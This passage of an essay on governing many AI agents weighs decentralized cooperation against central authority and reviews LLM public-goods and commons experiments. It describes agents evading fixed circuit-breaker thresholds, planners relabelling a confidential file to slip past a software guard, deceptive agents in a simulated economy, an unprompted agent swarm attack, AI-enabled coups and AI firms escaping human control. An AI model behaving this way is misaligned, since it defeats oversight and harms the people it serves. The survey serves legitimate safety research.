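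The outer layer is a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Agents inside can reach the outside world only through monitored gates. An agent buying surgical gloves, for example, sends its order to a gate, where a person or a checking program must approve it before any money moves. But the market is useful only because it affects the outside world, and each gate that makes it more useful is also another way for something harmful to get out.

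Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's legal identity, and so would any agent it creates. This deals with the renaming problem that weakened Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Agents would also register for particular roles, and the software would give them only the access those roles require. For instance, an agent registered as a data analyst could read certain tables but couldn't run code on the system that holds them.

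The audit record is a ledger that agents can add to but not change. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry invalidates the codes in all later ones. If a hospital receives faulty gloves, investigators can trace the order back through five or six agents to the one that accepted a false safety certificate. Deciding who should pay is harder when each agent made a small contribution. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole.

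An agent's reputation would determine which jobs it may take. For risky work, the agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or carelessly. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cheats who escape, as with the rare inspections in the Colombian forest experiment. If an agent can gain $500 by billing for tests it never ran, and the overseer catches 40 per cent of such frauds, the deposit has to be above $1,250. Because the overseer is also an AI system, somebody has to protect it from manipulation.

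Other measures charge agents for harm to the group. For example, a database shared by several agents gets worse for all of them when one fills it with repetitive text. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee based on how much a new entry repeats existing ones, so an agent would pay much more for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant than for one that adds something new. The fee addresses one kind of coordination failure, but it works only if the software can recognize useful information, and repetition is sometimes useful.

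Circuit breakers, which stock exchanges also use, would slow or stop trading when something looks wrong, such as a sudden jump in the number of deals or one group buying up most of the computing power. A mild alarm might raise fees for a few fast-trading agents, and a severe one would pause everything that isn't essential. Capable agents would learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so the proposal is to keep the triggers secret and change them over time. That may be necessary, but it is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's finding that rules last longer when the people who live under them can help to change them, because an agent's owner can't object to a rule she isn't allowed to see.

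Human overseers could investigate and intervene, and several independent bodies would share the work. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each deal can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so a market with a million deals a day would need more than 10,000 reviewers to check them all. Eleven reviewers could check one deal in a thousand. Software would check the rest, possibly with weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Tomašev and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how safe this arrangement is as the stronger systems approach general capability.

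An agent that checks everything twice for safety is slower and more expensive than a careless rival, so it will lose business if buyers can't tell them apart. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that buyers will pay extra for. Insurers could help by charging careless agents more or refusing to cover them. Certifiers and insurers would both have to estimate the risk of complicated jobs in advance, which isn't always possible.

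Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and say that many of the measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. They recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses. Deposits, ledgers and circuit breakers have long been used in markets where people trade, but that is weak evidence of how well they would work on agents that can copy themselves and search for gaps continuously.

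The design also needs someone to keep the register of identities, hold the deposits and operate the circuit breakers. Someone with the power to cancel a dangerous agent's identity could also cancel a competitor's. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the design needs some central machinery, and warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture it and use it against everyone else.

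## The case for central authority, and how far each proposal accepts it

People who favour central authority accept the risk that somebody will capture it, because they fear a greater danger. If a technology lets a handful of people kill millions, cooperation among everybody else offers little protection.

### When one actor is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks we have avoided one by luck, not by careful policy.

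Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, a government might close every physics department, but sooner or later a student would work out the secret or a spy would carry it abroad. It might confiscate glass, but pieces would still be lying around everywhere. Almost nobody wants to blow up a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it whatever the penalty. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", and in a world of 8 billion there would be over 8,000 of them.

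Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it's true.

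A hypothetical example shows why he worries about how many people have dangerous capabilities. Suppose each actor able to cause a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With *n* actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column shows this chance if defences stop 99 per cent of attempts.

| Actors | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with defences |
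|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 10% |

The assumption that actors are independent may not hold. If all 1,000 rely on the same faulty AI model, they may cause disasters together or not at all. In the extreme case, the yearly risk of any disaster falls to 0.1 per cent, but when disaster does occur, all 1,000 actors cause one at once. With imitation, by contrast, one attack makes the next more likely. Bostrom expects this after a first nuclear attack, when everyone would know that it could be done.

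The calculation also assumes that all actors add the same risk, though a careful laboratory adds much less than a terrorist group. In the middle column, the other actors do nothing, but in reality they might notice the attack, resist it or have filters in their buildings. Buterin's programme is meant to create the conditions in the last column. Even then, the risk rises as the capability spreads, so defences have to keep improving to hold it steady.

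Changing people's motives would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind only modestly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut it by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Halving the number of attackers prevents a disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance of this is about 5 per cent, since halving covers about 0.3 of one of the six steps.

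### Police and world government

Like Buterin, Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But he thinks this can't be enough if attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances. Narrower measures would help with particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. A general solution would need policing good enough to prevent nearly every attack and an authority able to make states cooperate, and the world currently lacks both.

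Bostrom imagines a system of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 a person each year, watching the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. Such a system would take years to build, but there might be only days of warning before an attack. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, though he admits that this would itself make oppression more likely.

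Policing citizens does little about dangers that come from governments. If a new weapon gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first, each state has a reason to attack for fear that the other will attack first. Stronger control at home might make this worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation and conscription. Against such a weapon, Bostrom wants a global authority that can ban it and inspect everyone.

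He lists the costs of both powers but doesn't try to weigh them against the benefits, so it would be wrong to read him as recommending the tags. His case for central authority is conditional and gets stronger the more likely a black ball is.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

The people who wanted to slow AI development in 2026 asked for much less. In a public letter, staff at AI laboratories called for government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a given capability level. It suggests that pacing might start with domestic rules.

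Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for compulsory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

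Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still has a good deal of faith in competition. When Anthropic recruits someone because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he no longer considers self-regulation enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, which is Bostrom's argument applied to perhaps half a dozen companies instead of 8 billion people.

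The regulators he has in mind could, according to Diario TI, block a model's release, its training or even its use inside the company that made it. A government agency would set capability thresholds that no model could cross without matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power. Outside evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, much as supervisors work inside some banks. The rules would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. Those companies would still be liable for damage, and individual American states could add stricter rules.

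A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to a control rod in a reactor. Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the company could build any number of generations within a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never reaches 12 months. A 90-day wait after each model would limit it to about four a year however fast the work becomes, and a 60-day wait to about six. A company might get round the rule by splitting a large advance into several small ones, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

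People disagree about whether anyone has this authority now. AI Futures Project claims that the American government could today make companies pace their work with almost no preparation, while one of its readers objects that no law allows this. Amodei asks for new laws. Abroad, he relies on negotiation with China, backed by limits on its access to advanced chips. He rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

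Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. He writes that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, and Anthropic is one of them. The proposal isn't merely self-serving, since his rules would bind Anthropic too and it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But an agency that slows everyone equally also keeps the leaders ahead. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", so getting other companies to copy it wouldn't make AI safe.

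### A decentralist reply

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel believes that plans to slow AI work only if advanced AI needs enormous computing centres that inspectors can find, which may not remain true. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* responds to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Goertzel describes the pause that Anthropic wanted to be able to make, in which laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and each could check that the others had stopped.

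Goertzel is building a system called Hyperon that is meant to run on scattered, ordinary computers with no central owner. If it succeeds, inspectors will have no obvious place to inspect. Its success is very uncertain, since by his own account his team is only approaching systems that could outperform the big companies' language models in some practical ways. A government can control large computing centres while advanced AI still depends on them, and even a few years of that control might be worthwhile.

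Goertzel's success would also make Bostrom's problem worse, because it would move the world down the table, from ten actors towards thousands, without any guarantee that defences improved as fast. Goertzel knows that openness alone isn't safe, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. He would therefore make the AI's abilities depend on a large shared network that keeps learning, so that anyone who copied the code and left would get a much weaker system. Participants could also inspect the AI's reasoning, which he thinks would give the public a better view than it has of a closed company.

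Being cut off from the network would then be a real punishment, similar to those used by the farmers Ostrom studied. But somebody has to decide whom to cut off. Goertzel plans constitutional limits and votes weighted by reputation, but he concedes that the richest participants could still capture the system and that he has no proven remedy.

He also concedes that a group with an AI a tenth as capable as the shared one might still design a pathogen that kills most of humanity, because an attacker needs an advantage in only one field and for a short time. He adds that secrecy at large companies gives no reliable protection either, since spies and rivals eventually learn how things work. That is a fair reason to doubt closed laboratories, but it doesn't address the threat from a single attacker, on which he and Bostrom largely agree.

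### When the authority is the danger

Central authority carries a risk similar to that of the single attacker, because one failure could affect everyone. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

AI makes it easier to seize power, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers or officials, who could refuse. An AI workforce could replace these helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* singles out three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems whose makers have given them secret loyalties, and a small group that alone has access to AI good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

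Suppose a president needs 100 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for catastrophes, except that each additional person makes disaster less likely. If 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance of full obedience rises to about 95 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently either, since they often wait to see which side is winning, but they can at least change sides halfway through.

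Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest remedies that involve a fair amount of government. They want rules against AI that helps with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and limits on how many military systems one person can direct. They would also give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. Evaluators inside companies are compatible with these remedies, but an agency that can stop any laboratory is less so, because a president who controlled it could stop every laboratory except one.

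Buterin's wariness of central authority also shapes his reply to Bostrom's freedom tags in *d/acc*, where he raises the possibility that Covid came from research that several governments had funded. That origin is still unproven, though governments have certainly run dangerous laboratories. He also points out that central control comes in degrees. A waiting period for half a dozen companies is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

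History doesn't settle whether governance should be centralized. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared central and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on international bodies for trade, the environment and other subjects. A single organization has more political weight and saves its members from duplicating work in many forums. But it tends to be slow and brittle, and strict rules make it harder to persuade countries to join. With many organizations, a country can choose the most lenient one, although competition between organizations can also be useful. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that design matters most, and that being locked into a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

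Large international bodies can be slow to reach agreement, as trade talks show. In 1947 about twenty countries agreed on tariff cuts in less than a year, but the round that began in 1986 had more than 120 participants and took over seven years. AI developers would produce many generations of models in that time. A global body could act faster if its members let a small technical staff make the decisions, but that would concentrate power further.

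### What each proposal accepts

None of the four proposals does without authority altogether, but they differ in what they would let it do.

| Proposal | Authority it accepts | What it rejects or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's decentralized cooperation | Institutions that support cooperation, of a kind he doesn't specify | Rejects pauses, limits on computing power and goals that people impose on AI |
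| Ostrom's polycentric governance | Courts and larger public bodies that recognize local rules and help enforce them | Rejects a single office with final power over everything |
| Buterin's defensive accelerationism | Liability, and an emergency cut in computing power for everyone at once | Rejects universal surveillance and limits that one country imposes on others |
| Drexler's AI services | People who make the important decisions and set the tasks | Leaves open who those people are and whether one government or company owns the services |

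Sutton accepts the least central authority. According to BetaKit, he objects even to open letters asking for a pause, which compel nobody. He would presumably also object to Amodei's thresholds, because they would let an agency decide which AI people may build.

Ostrom's work supports decentralization less than its reputation suggests, because most of the groups she admired could rely on courts and officials above them. Parts of Amodei's plan fit her ideas fairly well, such as a national minimum that states can exceed and monitors who have inside knowledge of the work. She would have asked whether the people at risk could help write the rules, which his plan leaves mostly to legislators and a specialist agency.

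Buterin contradicts Sutton most directly. Buterin's emergency pause is far more drastic than a 90-day wait and close to the kind Amodei rejects. But it has to apply to everyone, whereas Amodei's agency could single out one company. Buterin also distrusts plans for America to win the race and then dictate limits to China. He would rather do the hard work of agreeing on equal limits, though that requires a degree of trust that governments have seldom had in each other.

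Drexler disagrees with Sutton more about AI systems than about the state. His proposed AI services do the jobs people give them, and Sutton considers that kind of control over goals arrogant. Stopping other people from building dangerous agents would probably take some public authority, though Drexler doesn't say which.

Ostrom, Buterin and Drexler share Sutton's dislike of a world in which one AI or one office decides everything, and their work gives him practical reasons for it. Sutton could also take courts from Ostrom and liability from Buterin without contradicting anything he has said, since he agrees that people have to build institutions for cooperation. But he couldn't accept Buterin's emergency pause while he opposes all limits on computing power. He also couldn't adopt Drexler's services as the pattern for advanced AI, because their safety depends largely on having no goals of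 their own.

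## Whether many agents can cooperate without a ruler

Sutton could accept courts and liability, which deal with agents that break the rules. But the coordination objection is strongest when hardly anyone breaks the rules and every AI does more or less what its owner asks.

### Obedient machines, bad result

Andrew Critch (2021) describes such a world in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. "Multipolar" means having several powerful parties instead of one. In his main story, competing companies sell software that at first recommends more profitable decisions to managers and soon directs staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all firms switch to the software. The automated firms find they can deal fastest with one another. Together they mine, build and make robots until they need nothing from firms outside the group.

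For a long time people benefit from this. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so regulators can't point to any harm a court would recognize. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep expanding and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

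Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the strict countries have to follow or fall behind. Everybody still dies in both versions. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't much matter who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and she hurries to catch up.

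This is a problem for any plan that deals with agents one at a time. If a regulator shuts down one firm, its rivals take over its customers. If engineers give one firm's AI better goals that slow it down, the firm shrinks. Critch still wants AI systems with good goals, but he thinks we also have to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other.

Part of the disaster in this story is ordinary misalignment. An AI manager that served its shareholders wouldn't let them run out of oxygen, and Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are opaque and come from training for productivity. But obedient managers could also lead part of the way to the same outcome. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has its AI consult the board on every large decision and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other tells its AI not to wait and grows by 15 per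 cent. The first firm's share of their combined business falls from 50 per cent to 39 after ten years and to 21 after thirty. Long before then, its board will probably tell the AI to stop consulting it, and the AI will obey.

How bad this gets depends on how much caution slows a firm's growth. If the careful firm grew by 14.9 per cent instead of 10, it would still have over 49 per cent of the business after thirty years. Keeping people fed might slow a very rich automated economy by a similarly small amount. Waiting for people to make decisions could slow it far more, because the machines would stand idle in the meantime. The story is therefore more convincing about people losing control than about people running out of oxygen, although people who had lost control could not ensure that the oxygen lasted.

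Every board might prefer that all of them keep the consultations. They are in the same position as the four players with their tokens, and an agreement between them could break laws against cartels.

### When competition rewards cooperation

Competition has also produced much cooperation. Groups whose members help one another tend to beat groups whose members don't, and this is probably where humans get some of their kindness and their anger at cheats. Competing AI systems might develop similar tendencies. They could be better at cooperating than we are, since they can keep a permanent record of who cheated and may be able to inspect each other's workings.

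Many agents can cooperate without a ruler only if they deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect, power is roughly balanced among them, and they gain more by trading than by fighting. It also helps if they can't work out exactly when cheating would pay. People can't calculate every case, so they adopt a general rule against stealing and mostly keep to it. An agent that could would not need the rule and would steal whenever it came out ahead. This limit on calculation is likely to weaken as AI becomes more capable.

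The norms that survive competition may also protect fewer people than we would like. Merchants in the eighteenth-century Atlantic trade lent each other large sums on trust, and many of them dealt in slaves. They needed a good reputation among other merchants, and the people they sold could do nothing to damage it. Competition among AI systems could likewise preserve honesty between the systems but no concern for people, unless people have some say in which systems prosper.

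### How large a fine has to be

In the four-player token game, a player who keeps her 10 tokens gains 6, so a fine of more than 6 stops her if somebody always notices. Suppose instead that a monitor catches her with probability *p* and fines her *F* tokens. On average she loses *p* × *F*, and the fine deters her only if

*p* × *F* > 6.

At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be more than 12 tokens. At 25 per cent it has to be more than 24, and at 10 per cent more than 60.

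She can't pay a fine of 60 tokens, or even 24, because she holds only 22 if the other three contribute and she doesn't. A fine of 22 works only if the chance of detection is above 6/22, or about 27 per cent. Below that level, no fine she can pay is enough, and the group has to threaten something else, such as excluding her from later rounds. If the other three also keep their tokens, she holds only 10, and the chance of detection has to be above 60 per cent. Fines can therefore keep cooperation going more easily than they can start it.

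Monitors also sometimes accuse players who did contribute. If this happens with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 6. With a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat and a 10 per cent chance of accusing an honest player, the fine must exceed 15 tokens. At that level, an honest player loses about 1.5 tokens a round to false accusations.

Several of Ostrom's principles affect the numbers in this formula. Monitoring raises *p*, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes lower *q*. With clear boundaries, the group knows whom it can fine, and recognition by outside authorities helps it collect.

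Graduated sanctions look like a mistake by the same arithmetic. A first fine of 2 tokens won't deter someone who gains 6, even if she is certain to be caught. It makes more sense as a signal to people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do. An agent that cared only about tokens would commit the first offence and then comply, at least until its owner gave it a new name and it could be treated as a first offender again.

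Monitoring is also a public good, and someone has to pay for it. Suppose watching all four players costs 8 tokens a round. Full cooperation adds 24 tokens, so the group still gains 16. But a player who pays the whole cost herself ends with 8 tokens, fewer than the 10 she would have had if nobody cooperated. If all four split the cost equally, each ends with 14.

When farmers take turns drawing water, the next farmer is already waiting at the gate and can watch the current one with almost no extra effort. A group can also let the monitor keep the fines, but he will then be tempted to accuse innocent people, and he will earn nothing if everyone behaves. An online marketplace can take a small fee from every sale and use it to hire inspectors. The agents then don't have to organize anything, but the marketplace's owner gains some of a ruler's powers.

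### Five agents and a lake

Researchers have begun to test language models on these problems. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, put groups of five agents in charge of a shared resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit. Starting with a full lake, the agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12 tons, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons they would need to catch the same amount in the third.

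All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. The agents could not fine each other, but they could talk. Their conversations, which were mostly negotiation, reduced overuse by about a fifth.

Those models are now old, but *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025) repeated the experiment and largely confirmed the original results, including the effect of model size. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, put strong and weak models in the same group and found that the strong ones could lead the weak ones to behave like them. This could help on a network where the strongest agents behave well. Presumably a strong agent that overfishes could also lead weaker ones to overfish.

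### Models that reason their way to nothing

A model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at cooperating. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 new tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions to the shared pool by 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or fine one another and one whose members couldn't. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The agents couldn't talk, and the program shuffled their names every round so that none of them could build a reputation.

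All seven agents in a game normally ran on the same model. Some games used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
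| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3 tokens on average. One o1-mini agent justified its choice with roughly the textbook economic argument that giving nothing would earn it the most, since nothing in its group enforced cooperation.

The link between reasoning and free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with each of its three levels of reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although nearly 30 per cent of its choices at the highest level were free-riding. The researchers ran o1-preview and the highest level of o3-mini only once each, and all these models date from early 2025 or before. The experiment is good evidence that skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it doesn't show how the newest models would behave.

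The language models also imposed fewer fines per reward than people did, at most 0.9 compared with about 1.7. The model that fined most, o3-mini at its highest level, ended with 37 tokens a round per agent. Its contributions alone would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens, so the fines destroyed more than 10 and left each agent with less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Fines also wiped out the gains from cooperation in Ostrom's human groups that could fine but not talk.

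Hugo Dante tried Ostrom's experiment with language models. The abstract of his dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, says it reproduces the central results of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner. Ruan and Zhang (2026) report in *AgentCity* that the agents in a 2025 work by Dante earned everything the group could earn when they had both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, because one of the central results with people was that talk alone helped a great deal. If Ruan and Zhang are right, agents may be worse than people at keeping a promise that nobody enforces. The fishing agents did benefit from talk, so this probably depends on the model and the game.

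### The same models under different rules

When two groups of agents behave differently, the cause could be the models or the rules. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) separated the two by changing only one rule. In its game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to put enough into a common fund. If the fund falls short after a round, a rule decides which of them to eliminate. Elimination stands for a penalty such as shutting down a program. The study tested five rules on seven models in 228 situations, totaling 33,924 games.

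The share of agents eliminated depended heavily on both the rule and the model, as three of the seven show:

| What happens if the fund falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end, then all go | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent goes at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agents vote one out | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent goes | 48% | 71% | 46% |
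| The richest agent goes | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Changing only the rule moved this share by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But no rule was best for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the best rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ostrom thought that rules have to fit local conditions, and on a network of agents those conditions include which models people use. Rules that a marketplace has tested might become unsafe within a month if its customers switch to a new model.

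The rule that eliminated the poorest agent was never clearly the safest, with any model or in any situation. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The richer two hold 11, so they could reach the target without the third by giving up nearly everything. If nobody contributes in the first round, the rule removes the agent with 1. With GPT-5.1, Chen also ran a single-round version in which she deleted the sentence saying that the poorest would be eliminated but kept the rule itself. The poorest agent was then eliminated in 22 per cent of games, compared with 81 per cent when the sentence was included. Over three rounds the figure rose to 65 per cent, as the agents saw who disappeared and worked out the rule.

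Ostrom recommended penalizing those who fail to contribute, but none of these rules does that. Eliminating the poorest even punishes generosity, since an agent that gives becomes poorer. The agents could have voted out whoever gave least, but they tended to hoard their resources and rely on voting somebody else out. The experiment shows the risk of badly aimed penalties, but it does not show how the same models would behave if penalties targeted agents that failed to contribute.

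### What the monitor believes

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, studied how rules reach an agent and how software enforces them. An AI planner at one organization has a confidential file. A specialist at another organization would do the best job with it, but the planner may not send the file there without approval or an authorized removal of the sensitive parts. The study tried six arrangements, with 384 runs of each, and these four show the main differences:

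| Arrangement | Runs in which the file went out improperly |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed written rule, no enforcement | 0 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software guard that checks the file's original restrictions | 0 |

The first guard failed because some planners changed the file's label and then sent it. The designer had deliberately left this loophole, but nobody had told the planners to look for one. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 failures. In the fine calculation, the chance of detection is almost zero for an offender who alters the record the monitor relies on.

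No violations occurred with either the detailed rule or the second guard. Planners that had read the detailed rule never tried to send the file. With the second guard, planners tried in 51 runs, and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those runs they went on to finish the job properly, so the guard prevented little useful work.

Even a perfect score in 384 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. At that rate, a market with a million such transfers a day would have almost 10,000 violations daily. The planner was the only language model making choices in this experiment, so the results show how one agent responds to rules but provide little evidence about how a group behaves.

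### Good rules or good agents

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test agents together with the rules they live under, because agents that behave well individually can still do harm as a group. They call the tools and computing power that agents share "artificial commons". They want penalties that agents can understand, that are in proportion to the offence and that can be undone, not simply more punishment. They also think people should help choose the values built into the rules, even if AI systems eventually run them, because people bear the consequences.

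A second experiment by Abdullah X gives them some support. Four agents asked for shares of 100 units of computing power. When each GPT-4.1 Mini agent looked after its own interests, the group used the computing power with 99.7 per cent efficiency. When each agent tried to maximize the whole group's welfare, efficiency fell to 82.5 per cent. Some agents reasoned that the group's welfare justified asking for more than their own task needed, and when several did this, the computing power went to the wrong tasks. A cap on requests brought efficiency back to between 90 and 96 per cent. He noticed the drop in efficiency only after the main analysis and in only one model, so the result needs repeating.

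Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, goes further and argues that the remedy is a social contract for agents instead of better alignment of individual models. He cites a simulated economy called La Serenissima, in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and grew rich much faster than the honest ones. In *AgentCity*, he and Zhang propose that agents write the detailed rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. Every agent would have a human owner accountable for it. Both work for the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's design is based on the foundation's blockchain, which has its own token, so they have a stake in the answer.

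Ruan and Zhang believe that if most owners are reasonable and each agent serves its owner, the agents as a group will serve humanity. In Critch's story, the firms mostly do serve their owners, but competition between them harms humanity. Making owners responsible for their agents would help with fraud and broken contracts, but unless the law changed, it wouldn't help with a disaster to which every firm contributed a little by legal means.

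The main reply to the institutional view is that someone has to enforce the rules. In the seven-player game, an agent that withholds its 20 tokens gains about 15.4. Another agent would have to spend 6 tokens on a fine to cancel this gain. If the offender then contributed fully, the agent that fined it would get back about 4.6 tokens a round and recover the 6 tokens in two rounds. But the other five agents would gain just as much without spending anything, and in the last round a selfish agent has no reason to fine anyone. Enforcement therefore depends on agents that are willing to take a loss or are paid to enforce the rules.

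Based on their results, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly suggest that reliable cooperation depends less on general reasoning ability than on cultivating a concern for others. Models that cooperated more over time were 63 percentage points more likely to explain their choices in cooperative terms than models that increasingly defected. The difference is large, though a model's explanation may not be the true cause of its choice.

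The two views are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Good institutions reduce the goodwill a group needs by making monitoring easy and paying for enforcement out of fees. They can't eliminate the need for it, because the people or programs that collect the fees and judge disputes could cheat too. An inspector could watch them, but then someone would have to watch the inspector, so eventually the group has to rely on someone to do the job honestly without being watched.

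### What carries over from the games

These experiments have three to seven players, who usually can't leave or bring in friends. The instructions give the rules and often the payoffs. In real life people rarely know the payoffs so exactly and rely on habit, gossip and imitation instead. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) is an attempt to get closer to this, using a simulated commons in which agents see no explicit rewards, copy successful neighbours and punish those who break the group's norms. Ruan and Zhang designed a test with 50 to 1,000 agents.

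Most of the games also use the same model for every player. Seven copies of one model may cooperate because they reason the same way, while a rival company's agent might reason differently. The mixed groups in the lake game are more realistic, but one experimenter still controlled all the agents. On an open network, agents have different owners, who want different things and can change their agents' instructions partway through an interaction.

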